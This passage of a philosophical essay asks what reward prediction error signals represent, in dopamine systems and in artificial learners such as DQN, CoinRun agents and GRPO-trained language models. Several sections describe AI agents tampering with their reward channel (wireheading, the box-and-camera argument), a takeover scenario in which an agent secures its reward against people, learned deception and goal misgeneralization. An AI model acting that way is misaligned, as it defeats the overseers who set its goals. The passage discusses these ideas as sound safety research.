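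The signal could have further contents if the brain also uses it in other ways. *Representation learning with reward prediction errors* (Alexander, 2021) extends the role of dopamine signals to learning how to represent states. Suppose that juice worth 1 always follows a high tone and never a low one, but a monkey treats both tones as the same state. Its estimate settles near 0.5, and its errors stay near +0.5 and −0.5 however long it trains. It can eliminate these errors only by learning to treat the tones as different states. For a mechanism that separates states, the content of the errors might be that the monkey has grouped two different situations together.

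Not every use of an error involves dopamine. *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory* distinguishes signed errors, which are positive or negative, from unsigned errors, which give only the size of a surprise, so that +0.4 and −0.4 count the same. It tentatively links signed errors to dopamine and unsigned errors to noradrenaline, another chemical messenger. If that is right, a memory system's response to the size of a surprise is no reason to assign an extra content to dopamine.

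If a theory gives one burst two contents, whether that is a defect depends partly on whether both receivers use the same burst. The evidence that vigour depends on it is mixed. Floeder and colleagues found that mice ran equally fast just before a reward whether or not their dopamine had ramped up. A direct test would be to raise the error while keeping the animal's prospects the same, and check whether its vigour changed.

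It also matters whether a single condition explains both uses. If a factory whistle sends one shift home and brings in the next, both groups rely on its being six o'clock, so one content is enough for the whistle. Papineau gave this kind of answer about the kimu when he suggested that red could be what matters across many uses of ordinary eyesight. "Things are better than predicted" may not be a common content of this kind for dopamine, though it looks like one. The rat whose prospects rise from 0.1 to 0.3 shows that this condition can hold when extra effort is a waste.

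The signal's history of selection could rule out one of the candidate contents. On Pain and Mann's version of teleosemantics, the sender and receiver must share a function that comes from selection. If dopamine signalling persisted only because it improved learning, its effect on vigour would be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart, and would not contribute to its content. If selection favoured both effects, the theory gives no reason to exclude either.

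In that case, having two contents would be a defect only if the theory had to explain something that required the burst to be correct or mistaken overall. Cao sees no general problem with a signal that has several contents. The rat with prospects of 0.3 learns the right lesson but wastes energy, and we can explain both results only if the burst is correct for one receiver and mistaken for the other. The burst would have to be correct or mistaken overall if another part of the brain checked its accuracy and used the result in both learning and movement.

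## Is the reward signal the target, or evidence about it?

Shea's learner moves its estimates towards the rewards it receives, which improves them only if those rewards are a good guide. The rat's first drink of saccharin produced a reward input r of 1, which raised its estimate for the bottle. If the rat is pursuing r itself, the estimate became more accurate. But if r is only a sign of what the rat pursues, such as usable energy, then the sign was misleading and the estimate got worse.

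On the constitutive reading, r is the quantity that the learner pursues. A reward of 1 is worth 1 by definition, so r cannot be mistaken. On the evidential reading, r is an observation of some further quantity that the learner pursues. Exam marks can play either role. If a teacher adds up the marks on a French exam wrongly and gives 90 instead of 60, a pupil who wants only high marks has got what they wanted, but a pupil who wants to speak good French is misled about how good their French is.

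Textbooks usually assume something like the constitutive reading. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, quotes Richard Sutton's 2004 statement of it, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives.

The TD formula is the same on both readings, but an error signal can be wrong in more ways on the evidential one. On the constitutive reading, the rat's burst at the saccharin is correct because the drink was worth 1 more than the rat's estimate of 0. On the evidential reading, the burst matches the gap between the estimate and the evidence, but it is wrong if it represents how much better the drink was than estimated. Whether the error signal was correct in the disconnected juice tube case also depended on which of these it represented, but the misleading feedback there came from an old estimate, whereas here it comes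 from r itself.

### Two demands on reward

De Font-Reaulx (2026) gives the fullest defence of the evidential reading in *Evidentialism about Reward*. The argument starts from two demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people and animals. It has to supply the signals that update values, so it should be simple enough to be innate, and it has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. De Font-Reaulx argues that the nativist view, which identifies reward with innate signals, meets only the first demand, while the goal-based view, which identifies reward with achieving acquired goals, meets only the second.

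For a nativist, a $20 bill has value only because it leads to more innate signals. This suits the TD rule, but de Font-Reaulx objects that it makes science and love mere means of triggering innate signals, which is an old complaint against the theory that people want only pleasure. De Font-Reaulx also objects that the view implies the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces the signal. Producing the signal without its normal cause is called wireheading. People regard mild versions, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can resist them on reflection.

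The wireheading objection is stronger for people than for mice. Han's mice worked for stimulation of the vagus nerve, as a nativist would expect, but an evidentialist can reply that the mice could not have known the signal was artificial.

De Font-Reaulx objects to the goal-based view because people presumably learn their goals, and that learning needs a target. If the target is another learned goal, the same problem arises for that goal. A defender could stop the regress by positing a few innate goals, but that concedes a good deal to nativism. De Font-Reaulx adds that a goal like proving a famous conjecture works very differently in the mind from a simple reinforcer like calories.

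His solution is to give the two jobs to different things. Reward signals are innate and simple, and they update the agent's values. What the agent pursues is a further quantity that he calls basic value, and the signals are evidence about it. He compares this with seeing how far away something is. Light from an object produces a signal at the retina, and the signal updates the brain's estimate of distance, but the estimate is about the distance and not about the retina. (In vision, constancy mechanisms offer one reason for saying so.)

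On this view, a person's target stays the same while their estimates change. An artificial reward is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works. Reasoning can change an estimate without any new reward. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

### The model with a hidden parameter

In the formal version, a parameter θ, hidden from the agent, determines u_θ(s, a, s′), the basic value of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ, and updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule.

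Suppose a new berry is equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Good berries taste pleasant 80% of the time, and bad berries taste pleasant 30% of the time. After one pleasant taste, the probability that the berry is good is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73, so its estimated value rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second pleasant taste raises it to 0.88. The estimate is about the berry's value, and the taste is evidence about that value.

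An animal doesn't need to carry out these calculations. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary TD learning also works if o takes the place of r:

δ = o + γV(s′) − V(s)

When the learner stores a separate value for each state, its estimates approach the true values under the usual conditions for TD learning, provided that the signal is unbiased about one-step basic value:

average of o, given s, a and s′ = u_θ(s, a, s′)

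Such a signal can be wrong every time and still produce an accurate estimate. If a fruit has a basic value of 0.5 and the signal is 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half, the estimate settles around 0.5. A constant bias, however, does not average out. His example of failure is a mind whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal follows sugar. If sweets have a basic value of 0.2 but always produce a signal of 1, the estimate goes to 1, and eating more sweets will not correct it.

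The condition says when learning succeeds, given a basic value. It is less help in finding out what the basic value is, because every signal is unbiased about something:

| What the learner pursues | Basic value of sweets | Average signal | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy eating | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sugar | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The signal itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A TD learner would have the same signals, estimates and errors in all three rows. The last row is the constitutive reading, so a learner that only does TD updates would behave the same way on either reading. The person who reads the calorie count differs from this learner because they have a source of information about the donut other than the reward from eating it.

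### Learning about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell reached a similar view in a 2024 post, *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They distinguish "learning" from "learning about". A system can learn, in that its behaviour adapts, without having an internal picture of anything. People also learn about their values. Someone who is disappointed by a thing they thought they wanted discovers that a belief about themselves was false. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward is the evidence for such beliefs.

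Their main example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The taste is rewarding, so the diner's estimate of the dish's value goes up. Then someone says that escamoles are ant larvae, and the diner's disgust brings the estimate down. Hearing that the dish is healthy raises the estimate again, this time without any reward signal. Finally, the diner reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. That aversion would have produced the disgust whatever the diner's values were, so the disgust is weaker evidence than it seemed, and the diner partly reverses the drop it caused.

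Statisticians call this last step explaining away, in which learning of one cause of an observation makes its other possible causes less likely. The step distinguishes the evidential reading from the target reading, because a learner that took r as its target would have no reason to discount a reward on learning where it came from. The example is only an illustration, and Wentworth and Lorell offer no experiment that measures how much people discount rewards in this way.

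### What the evidence is about

If reward is evidence of basic value, we need to know what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it only by its role in the mind, as the quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. A critic can object that this leaves the content of reward as open as before. A rat with an estimate of 0.9 for one bottle and 0.4 for another will work harder for the first whether its estimates concern sweetness, energy or survival, so any of the three could fit this definition.

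De Font-Reaulx considers the related worry that his view requires values to exist in the world. He replies by imagining a man, Kurt, who optimizes for holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. Whether anything makes his estimates accurate is a further question.

The reply answers the worry about whether values exist, but it doesn't help much with content. We understand Kurt because we already know, presumably from what he says, that his estimates are about holiness, and a rat can't tell us what its estimates are about. Setting accuracy aside also creates a problem, because calling the sugar signal "misleading" implies that there is some condition under which the estimates would be accurate.

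In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx argues that agents represent value, like weight, as something that exists independently of them. He also thinks that evolution has plausibly tuned minds to interpret reward signals in a way that steers agents towards what is good for them. That would give value estimates a condition of accuracy, much as teleosemantics does. But "good for them" could mean energy, health or survival, so the vertical problem comes back.

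Wentworth and Lorell give a different answer in a second post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television showing an object that exists only as computer graphics. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will be there later, because treating the pictures as views of one object is the most compact way to describe them. Similarly, they hold that a person's values are whatever consistent valuation most compactly accounts for that person's reward signals. If half the screen turns blue, viewers attribute the change to the television rather than the object. Someone who feels a rush from a drug can likewise conclude that the drug has interfered with the reward signal.

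A commenter on the post described rats that dislike salt until they are short of it, and thought it more insightful to say that they always value a balanced body than that their values change. The reply was that the rats' values haven't changed if a single valuation describes the rewards before and after they run short more compactly. This at least gives a method for choosing contents, and it agrees with the restored-balance reading of thirsty mice.

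The method gives less support to the idea that saccharin fools a rat. "Sweet things are good" describes rewards from sugar and saccharin more briefly than "energy is good, but saccharin produces a false signal". Compactness therefore favours the first description, unless the response to saccharin fades or the description must also cover other signals, such as those from the gut. Drugs raise a similar difficulty. Another commenter pointed out that some people say they love a drug while others say it hijacks their reward system, and the same rush could underlie both reports.

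### True and observed reward

Work on artificial agents avoids part of this difficulty by stipulating what the true reward is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so it observes the maximum reward.

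They proved that without some limit on corruption, no agent can learn the true reward. Suppose the robot observes 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes a cake. Two hypotheses fit equally well:

| Hypothesis | True reward in shower | True reward for cake |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate | 1 | 0.6 |
| The sensor shows 1 minus the true reward | 0 | 0.4 |

The true rewards for each activity add up to 1 across the two rows, so if the robot gains reward under one hypothesis by switching activities, it loses the same amount under the other. More observations of the same kind can't help the robot decide between the hypotheses, because both predict the same observations.

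Everitt and colleagues compared an agent that treats reward as evidence with one that maximizes observed reward. They assumed that only a few states were corrupt, that the agent could move freely and that good states were common. Even under these assumptions, both agents lost almost as much as possible in the worst case. With ten states that might be corrupt, the average loss approaches 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 per step. The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts an observed reward that is too high.

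This limits how far the evidential reading can rule out wireheading. De Font-Reaulx says that a rational evidentialist agent would not wirehead, because doing so would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target. That removes a motive for tampering with a signal the agent knows to be false, but it does not protect an agent that cannot tell which signals are false.

Learning about a state's reward from other states does protect the agent. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can also observe each state's reward from the other state, and it observes "0 and 1" in both, it can be sure that these are the true rewards, since otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.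 More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's reward from one state it knows to be safe, or by majority vote from more than 2q states.

Reading a donut's calorie count fits this description, since the information doesn't come from tasting the donut. The signals that come from a mouse's blood after the bottle is gone might play a similar role for drinks.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a person's preferences as the hidden quantity. A person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows its parameter θ. The robot learns about θ from what the person does. It is supposed to help satisfy the person's desires without acquiring them. For example, a robot that sees someone wanting coffee in the morning should fetch coffee, not want to drink it.

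Their office supplies example shows that the result depends heavily on how the robot interprets its evidence. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, two paperclips are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two paperclips. Suppose the robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely and assumes that the person chooses as if alone. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

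Everitt and colleagues note that such a robot can also systematically misread a person and come to believe that the person likes a state much more than they do. Still, in both models there is a fact about what the evidence is evidence of, because the researchers specified it when they defined the models.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines what happens when an agent has to work out for itself what its rewards are about. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a simple case in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads.

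So far, every reward has matched both the number on the box and the number at the camera. The distality problem arises again, this time between the agent's own hypotheses about which number determines the reward. Unlike the frog, the agent has to choose between them itself, because its plans depend on the answer. It can also test them, as the frog can't, by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera.

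Suppose the box displays 0.3, the paper has a 1 written on it, and the agent receives a reward of 1. "Reward matches the number on the box" is now false, but "reward matches the number the camera sees" still fits the evidence. In Cohen and Hutter's account, the agent would then try to keep the camera seeing a 1 forever. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or interfering people, and they argue that this would leave none for human survival.

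But the experiment refutes the box only if the agent is asking what its reward will be. An agent that takes reward as evidence has a further hypothesis to consider:

| Hypothesis | Reward it predicts with the paper in place | After a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward always matches the box | 0.3 | refuted |
| Reward always matches what the camera sees | 1 | survives |
| The goal is a high number on the box, and reward is usually a sign of it | 1, as a false sign | survives |

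On the third hypothesis, the piece of paper has only made the camera's reading false, so the evidential agent learns nothing new about its goal from the experiment. The agent is still not safe, because it cannot rule out that its goal was the reward all along. Cohen and colleagues make this point about an agent whose observations inform it about its goal. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied because the reward was sent, and "no observation can refute that".

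The larger argument, for agents that can interfere with their own feedback, rests on six assumptions, here in plain words:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its rewards come from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs tests when they are worth their cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the box and against the camera.
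4. It can test the two possibilities without risking much reward.
5. It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure its rewards against people.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a contest for that power.

The last two assumptions concern the danger, not what reward represents. The third matters most for content. An agent built with a strong expectation that rewards are about the world could keep pursuing the number on the box, and de Font-Reaulx's agent needs such an expectation to dismiss artificial rewards. Evolution might have given animals one. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen is least sure of assumptions 2, 3 and 4. In deliberately optimistic estimates, he gives each a 25 to 40% chance of failing for roughly a third of very advanced agents.

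### Whether a trained agent pursues reward at all

Alex Turner objected in 2022 that reward need not be what a trained agent pursues. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a program gets a reward each time it picks up a coin, training might produce a program that seeks coins and never represents reward. That program learns because r changes it, but r is neither its target nor evidence about its target or anything else.

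Cohen accepts in the same essay that this can happen, since a chess program can earn every available reward by trying to win at chess. But he argues that it can't happen in general, because some tasks require an agent to find out what produces reward. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must test ideas about where the points come from and then act on the best one. The objectors answered that a human player starts with expectations about what counts as success in a game and adjusts them. Cohen replied that when reward measures success, looking for the source of success is the same as looking for the source of reward. He thinks an agent that had found this strategy useful in games would consider it elsewhere.

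The reply shows that a capable agent will probably have to use information about reward, but not that it pursues reward for its own sake. Success and reward coincide in the video game, just as the box and the camera do before anyone holds up the paper, so an agent could play well while pursuing either. Cohen's more modest claim, that an agent will probably consider a hypothesis like the box, is harder to reject. He says his critics confuse it with the claim that the agent will consider nothing else.

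Turner's side also notes that people learn partly by reinforcement, yet don't devote their lives to maximizing dopamine. Cohen answers that people are not purely reinforcement learners. Sexual attraction, for example, begins before any sexual experience has rewarded it, and other instincts may restrain people from pursuing dopamine. Turner's side had argued that genes could hardly specify a learned concept inside the brain, since no one knows in advance where it will form. Cohen's example suggests that genes can somehow do this. If so, people's indifference to dopamine is weak evidence about a program shaped only by its training.

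Later writers tend to treat both outcomes as possible. In a 2024 position paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that future systems could learn to deceive people to get higher reward, and could also learn undesirable goals of their own that carry over to new situations. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), describes a mechanism that allows for either. In many learning programs, a planner compares possible plans using value estimates stored in a part called the critic. The reward function is applied only after the program has carried out a plan. Whether the program selects a plan to tamper with the reward function therefore depends on the values it has already learned.

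Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, although it would produce a large reward, because they place a low value on becoming addicted. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, in effect editing their own reward function to agree with their values. But further training moves the learned values closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. Byrnes warns that a program trained too much will exploit those mistakes, but that stopping the training early creates other problems.

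An evidentialist would say that the person who refuses the drug is discounting a signal they know to be misleading. Turner could say that the drug has never had a chance to change that person's values. The two descriptions imply different results if the person takes the drug anyway. If knowing where the rush comes from keeps their estimate of the drug's value low, they are treating reward as evidence. If the estimate climbs with every dose despite what they know, at least part of their brain is learning from reward regardless of what that reward is evidence of.

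## What fixes the content of an error signal in an artificial learner

Some of the doubt about what dopamine represents may come from not knowing what the neurons compute. In an artificial learner the computation is known, because programmers write the error formula and can print every reward, estimate and error the program produces. If it is still unclear what an error of 0.4 represents, more measurements of the program will not help.

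Three kinds of fact might supply the content: what the designers intended, what happened in training, and how the program uses the signal now.

### A game-playing agent

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games as well as people do. Its input is the values of the pixels on the screen, and its reward is the game score. A neural network estimates the value Q of each action, and the program corrects these estimates with the error

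δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where a is the action just taken and a′ is the best action in the new state.

Suppose that a game gives one point for each enemy ship destroyed. The agent fires at a ship when its estimate for firing is 0.6, and the game ends with that shot, so there is no later value to add. A hit gives an error of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a miss gives 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The error could be about points on the counter, ships destroyed, or the change in the pixels when a ship vanishes. These always go together while the game works properly, but faults in the game can separate them:

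| Event | δ | If about points | If about ships | If about pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shot hits | +0.4 | correct | correct | correct |
| The shot misses, but the counter adds a point | +0.4 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| The shot hits, but the counter is stuck | −0.6 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| The shot misses, but the screen stops showing the ship | −0.6 | correct | correct | wrong |

DQN's designers used the score as the reward for every game, so their intention supports reading the error as being about points. But another engineer might run the same code to get a program that destroys ships, using the counter only as a convenient measure. When the counter adds a point after a miss, the error would be false in her program and true in theirs, although both programs carry out the same steps. Designers may also have no relevant intention, for example if they never considered what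 should happen when the counter sticks. And since intentions are themselves mental representations, appealing to them can't explain content in general, though it may be good enough for artefacts.

Butlin's account of functions offers a way to use the history of training instead. Training preserves the network weights that bring about the right kind of feedback and changes the others, much as natural selection preserves useful traits. A feature that training has stabilised has the function of producing the effect that stabilised it. In DQN the feedback is the score. If the counter had regularly added points after misses, the agent would have learned to miss, so the history of training also supports the reading that the signal is about points rather than ships.

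However, the argument about the counter also applies to the number in the computer's memory that carries the score to the learning rule, since a fault in that number would have changed the training too. The training history therefore seems to make the number in memory a better candidate for the signal's content than the points, which is the distality problem again. On a consumer-based theory, a rat's error signal can represent the food that kept its ancestors alive rather than the reward input. For DQN, the only comparable thing beyond the score is the purposes of the people who built it.

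DQN's programmers wrote the error calculation, and training changed only the weights that produce the Q-values. Butlin notes that learning methods have their own functions, which come from natural selection or design. The function of δ would then come from DQN's designers, while training would determine what the Q-values track.

Present use can give a third answer. Engineers often stop an agent's learning once it plays well enough. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q-value and no longer needs to compute errors, so only the Q-values still have a use. If someone installs this agent in a version of the game without a points counter, it will go on shooting ships. Its Q-values can't be right about points, because there are none, so if anything counts as success, it is destroying ships.

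Tan's *Can machines have desires?* draws on the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's view that something is a reward to an agent if representing it produces a learning signal. Tan argues that some reinforcement-learning programs meet this condition. In DQN, though, the network could represent a ship's destruction perfectly without producing any reward, because the reward comes from the score counter. Only the score itself could represent the rewarding event in the program, so this approach also favours points or the number in memory as the signal's content.

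### An exact copy

If training fixes the content, two identical agents with different training histories can have error signals with different contents. Philosophers discuss this problem using Donald Davidson's example of Swampman, an imaginary creature that forms by chance in a swamp and matches Davidson atom for atom. Theories that base content on history imply that Swampman's states represent nothing, because it has no history. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls Swampman the scariest threat to such theories.

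An ordinary copy of a trained agent is unlike Swampman because its weights result from the training that stabilised them in the original. A closer match would be an identical file that a random-number generator produced by chance. Butlin also discusses a program that learns to imitate a trained agent by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input.

| Agent | Origin of its weights | Content according to its history | Content according to its present use |
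|---|---|---|---|
| Trained original | feedback from the score | points | depends on what counts as success now |
| Copied file | copied from the original | points | same as the original |
| Imitator | feedback on whether it matched the original's choices | the original's choices | same as the original |
| Chance duplicate | luck | none | same as the original |

Butlin asks which systems are agents, and answers that it depends on their history. An agent remains an agent after it stops learning. The imitator is not an agent, because its training was never sensitive to the consequences of its actions. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do.

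Applied to content, this has the odd result that when the chance duplicate resumes training, its errors would at first be about nothing and would slowly come to be about points. Yet the original, resuming under identical conditions, would compute the same errors and make the same choices. An engineer repairing one of the two programs would have no reason to care which it was. A defender of the historical view can reply that the engineer would still need a standard for calling something a fault, and that no such standard applies to the duplicate's first shots.

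Some philosophers have tried to supply a standard that doesn't depend on history. Schroeder bases functions on regulation, in which a system carries information about whether it has reached a goal state and uses that information to reduce the remaining difference. A TD learner fits this description closely, since it corrects its estimates until the average error is 0. The chance duplicate's estimates would therefore have content as soon as it started learning. Bence Nanay bases functions on what would contribute to an organism's fitness. A program has no fitness, so his theory would need a substitute for it.

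Hundertmark argues that both theories face a dilemma, because both depend on what a system is disposed to do. Schroeder's theory, for example, requires that the system would change a representation that didn't match the world. If this requirement applies to the system's actual circumstances, content is too easy to lose, since a blindfold would leave visual images without any. Similarly, DQN's estimates would lose their content whenever someone switched off learning or disconnected the score.

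Alternatively, the content could depend on what the system would do under standard conditions, with learning on and the score connected. But Hundertmark argues that the most plausible candidates for what makes those conditions standard are design and selection, which are historical. The chance duplicate has no designer, so it would again lack content.

Hundertmark thinks it is more promising to assign functions to types of system than to individuals, but doubts that this avoids cases like Swampman. The approach is easier to apply to programs in one way, because the duplicate runs the same code with the same weights and so clearly belongs to the same type. But the duplicate also belongs to the wider type of all programs that run this code, including ones that play games without ships. We would still have to explain which type determines the signal's function, and this is the original question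 in a new form.

### The coin and the end of the level

Nobody can rerun the frog's evolution with the flies and the small, dark specks in different places, but CoinRun, a simple video game, allows that kind of experiment. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, states that the goal is to collect the single coin at the far right of each level, and that the coin is the only source of reward.

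In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where a coin worth a reward of 10 always lay beside the end wall, so an agent that reached the coin had also reached the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

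Besides a critic, these agents have an actor that chooses moves. The team measured the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent passed through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An actor with the same target as the critic should have stayed by the wall or come back, so the actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

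Later work makes the difference between the two parts less surprising. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared a representation with agents that had separate ones, on 16 games, including CoinRun. When the representations were separate, the actor's successive states carried more information about the action taken, and each of the critic's states carried more information about the next.

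The critic's mistake, if it is one, carries over into the error signal. Suppose, with invented numbers and γ at 1, that the critic's estimate is 9 just before the wall and 5 beyond it. When the agent passes through the wall, δ = 0 + 5 − 9 = −4. If the estimates are about the coin, and the agent ran past it earlier, both estimates are false and the −4 represents a loss that never happened. If they are about the wall, the −4 is accurate. But if the agent reaches the coin mid-level, where the estimate is 4, the level ends with a reward of 10 and δ = 10 − 4 = 6, whether or not a wall is near. The error is therefore calculated from estimates that depend on the wall and a reward that depends on the coin.

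The designers' intention clearly favours the coin, while present use favours the wall for the critic. Training history supports either choice, as history did for the frog. Millikan's approach would favour the coin because it produced the rewards, whereas Neander's would favour the wall because the critic had become sensitive to it. On Buckner's forward-looking theory, the answer depends on the levels to come. Further errors would move the estimates towards the coin if coins were placed at random, but not if they were always at the end.

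Another of Langosco's experiments separated the influence of colour from that of shape. Agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had much more influence than shape, although every reward in training had come from an object that was both yellow and a line.

Newer experiments confirm the CoinRun result. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent could have done slightly better just by getting stuck less often and avoiding monsters and lava, so it probably collected most of its coins in passing.

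More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why an agent can keep the wrong target when such levels are rare. If the coin is elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 10 points in that level, or 0.01 per level on average. Training for the highest average reward does little to correct such a small loss. The paper proposes choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, which will include levels with the coin in an unusual place.

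These remedies also bring the possible sources of content into agreement. Once an agent has trained with coins in many places and seeks them wherever they are, the designers' intention, the training and the present use all point to the coin. In the 2023 study, the agent forms two hypotheses about the true reward so that a person can pick the right one, which brings in the intention more directly. Engineers can therefore remove much of the indeterminacy from a particular agent, but it remains undecided whether the signal represents the coin or the pixels that display it.

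### Errors without a stored prediction

The learning algorithm also affects what an error signal could be about. Langosco's agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which relies on a critic. The program uses δ to correct the critic's stored estimates, as in Shea's account, and also to make actions more or less likely.

Developers also used PPO to train language models, but the critic was typically another network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without a critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. The signal for answer i is

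Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers to a mathematics question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the signals are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the signals depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. If the program computes the variance by dividing by one less than the number of answers, the standard deviation is 0.58 and the signals are ±0.87.

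A correct answer gets a signal of +1 in this group, but only +0.58 if three of the four answers are correct, and 0 if all four are. The signal therefore depends on the other answers, and the program stores no prediction for it to correct. Suppose that the model actually gets this question right 25% of the time. The signal of +1 then has several possible contents:

| Candidate content | Is +1 correct? |
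|---|---|
| This answer scored one standard deviation above its group | yes |
| This answer scored one standard deviation above the model's usual result | no, the true figure is 1.73 |
| A stored prediction was too low | no, there was no such prediction |
| This answer came from good reasoning | depends on how the model reached it |

On the group reading, only a calculation error could make the signal wrong. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the group's average as an estimate of the model's usual result, so the signal can often be wrong. If the model succeeds 25% of the time and writes four answers, all four will be wrong in about 32% of groups. Every signal in those groups is 0, so the model learns nothing from them. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the average reward is about 0.36 rather than 0.25, so the model seems better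 at the question than it is.

Yang and colleagues prove that in these mixed groups the signal, before the program divides it by the standard deviation, is on average too low for hard questions and too high for easy ones. It is always too low when the model's chance of success is below one divided by the number of answers in the group. They also report that correcting this bias improved training on five mathematics benchmarks. This gives some support to reading the signal as an estimate of how the answer compares with the model's usual result, because that reading explains an avoidable failure that would not be an error under the group reading.

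Even so, the signal would not be a metarepresentation. The model's usual result is a fact about how often its answers succeed, and no part of the program has to represent it. The update can work without representing it because subtracting the same number from every reward for a question doesn't change the average direction of the update. *DeepSeekMath* describes even PPO's value estimate as a baseline that reduces random variation in the updates. The critic needs errors measured against its own estimates, but the actor mainly needs to learn which actions did better than others. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) found that replacing the critic with a group estimate matched or exceeded PPO's performance on a set of standard benchmarks.

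The last row of the table presents a disjunction problem. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) divides a model's chance of success into a part from reasoning and a part from another source. For example, a model might guess the right option on a multiple-choice test. If one answer out of 16 is correct, its signal is √15 (about 3.87), compared with 1 if half the answers are correct, so a lone lucky guess would get a very large signal. That signal is mistaken if it represents good reasoning, as the designers presumably wanted, but not if it represents passing the check.

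The signal can also conflict with what its designer intended. Suppose each answer earns a bonus for differing from the others in its group. A designer might want to credit an answer only for its own reward, or also for its effect on the other answers' rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) derives an exact estimator for each aim and shows that GRPO achieves neither. If the designer's intention fixed the signal's content, the signal would be systematically wrong in this case.

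### Error units that nobody designed

Engineers wrote the error formulas for DQN, PPO and GRPO, but researchers have found signals resembling TD errors inside language models, where no engineer put them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They gave it simple learning tasks in text. Its weights stayed fixed, so it had to learn from the results in its prompt.

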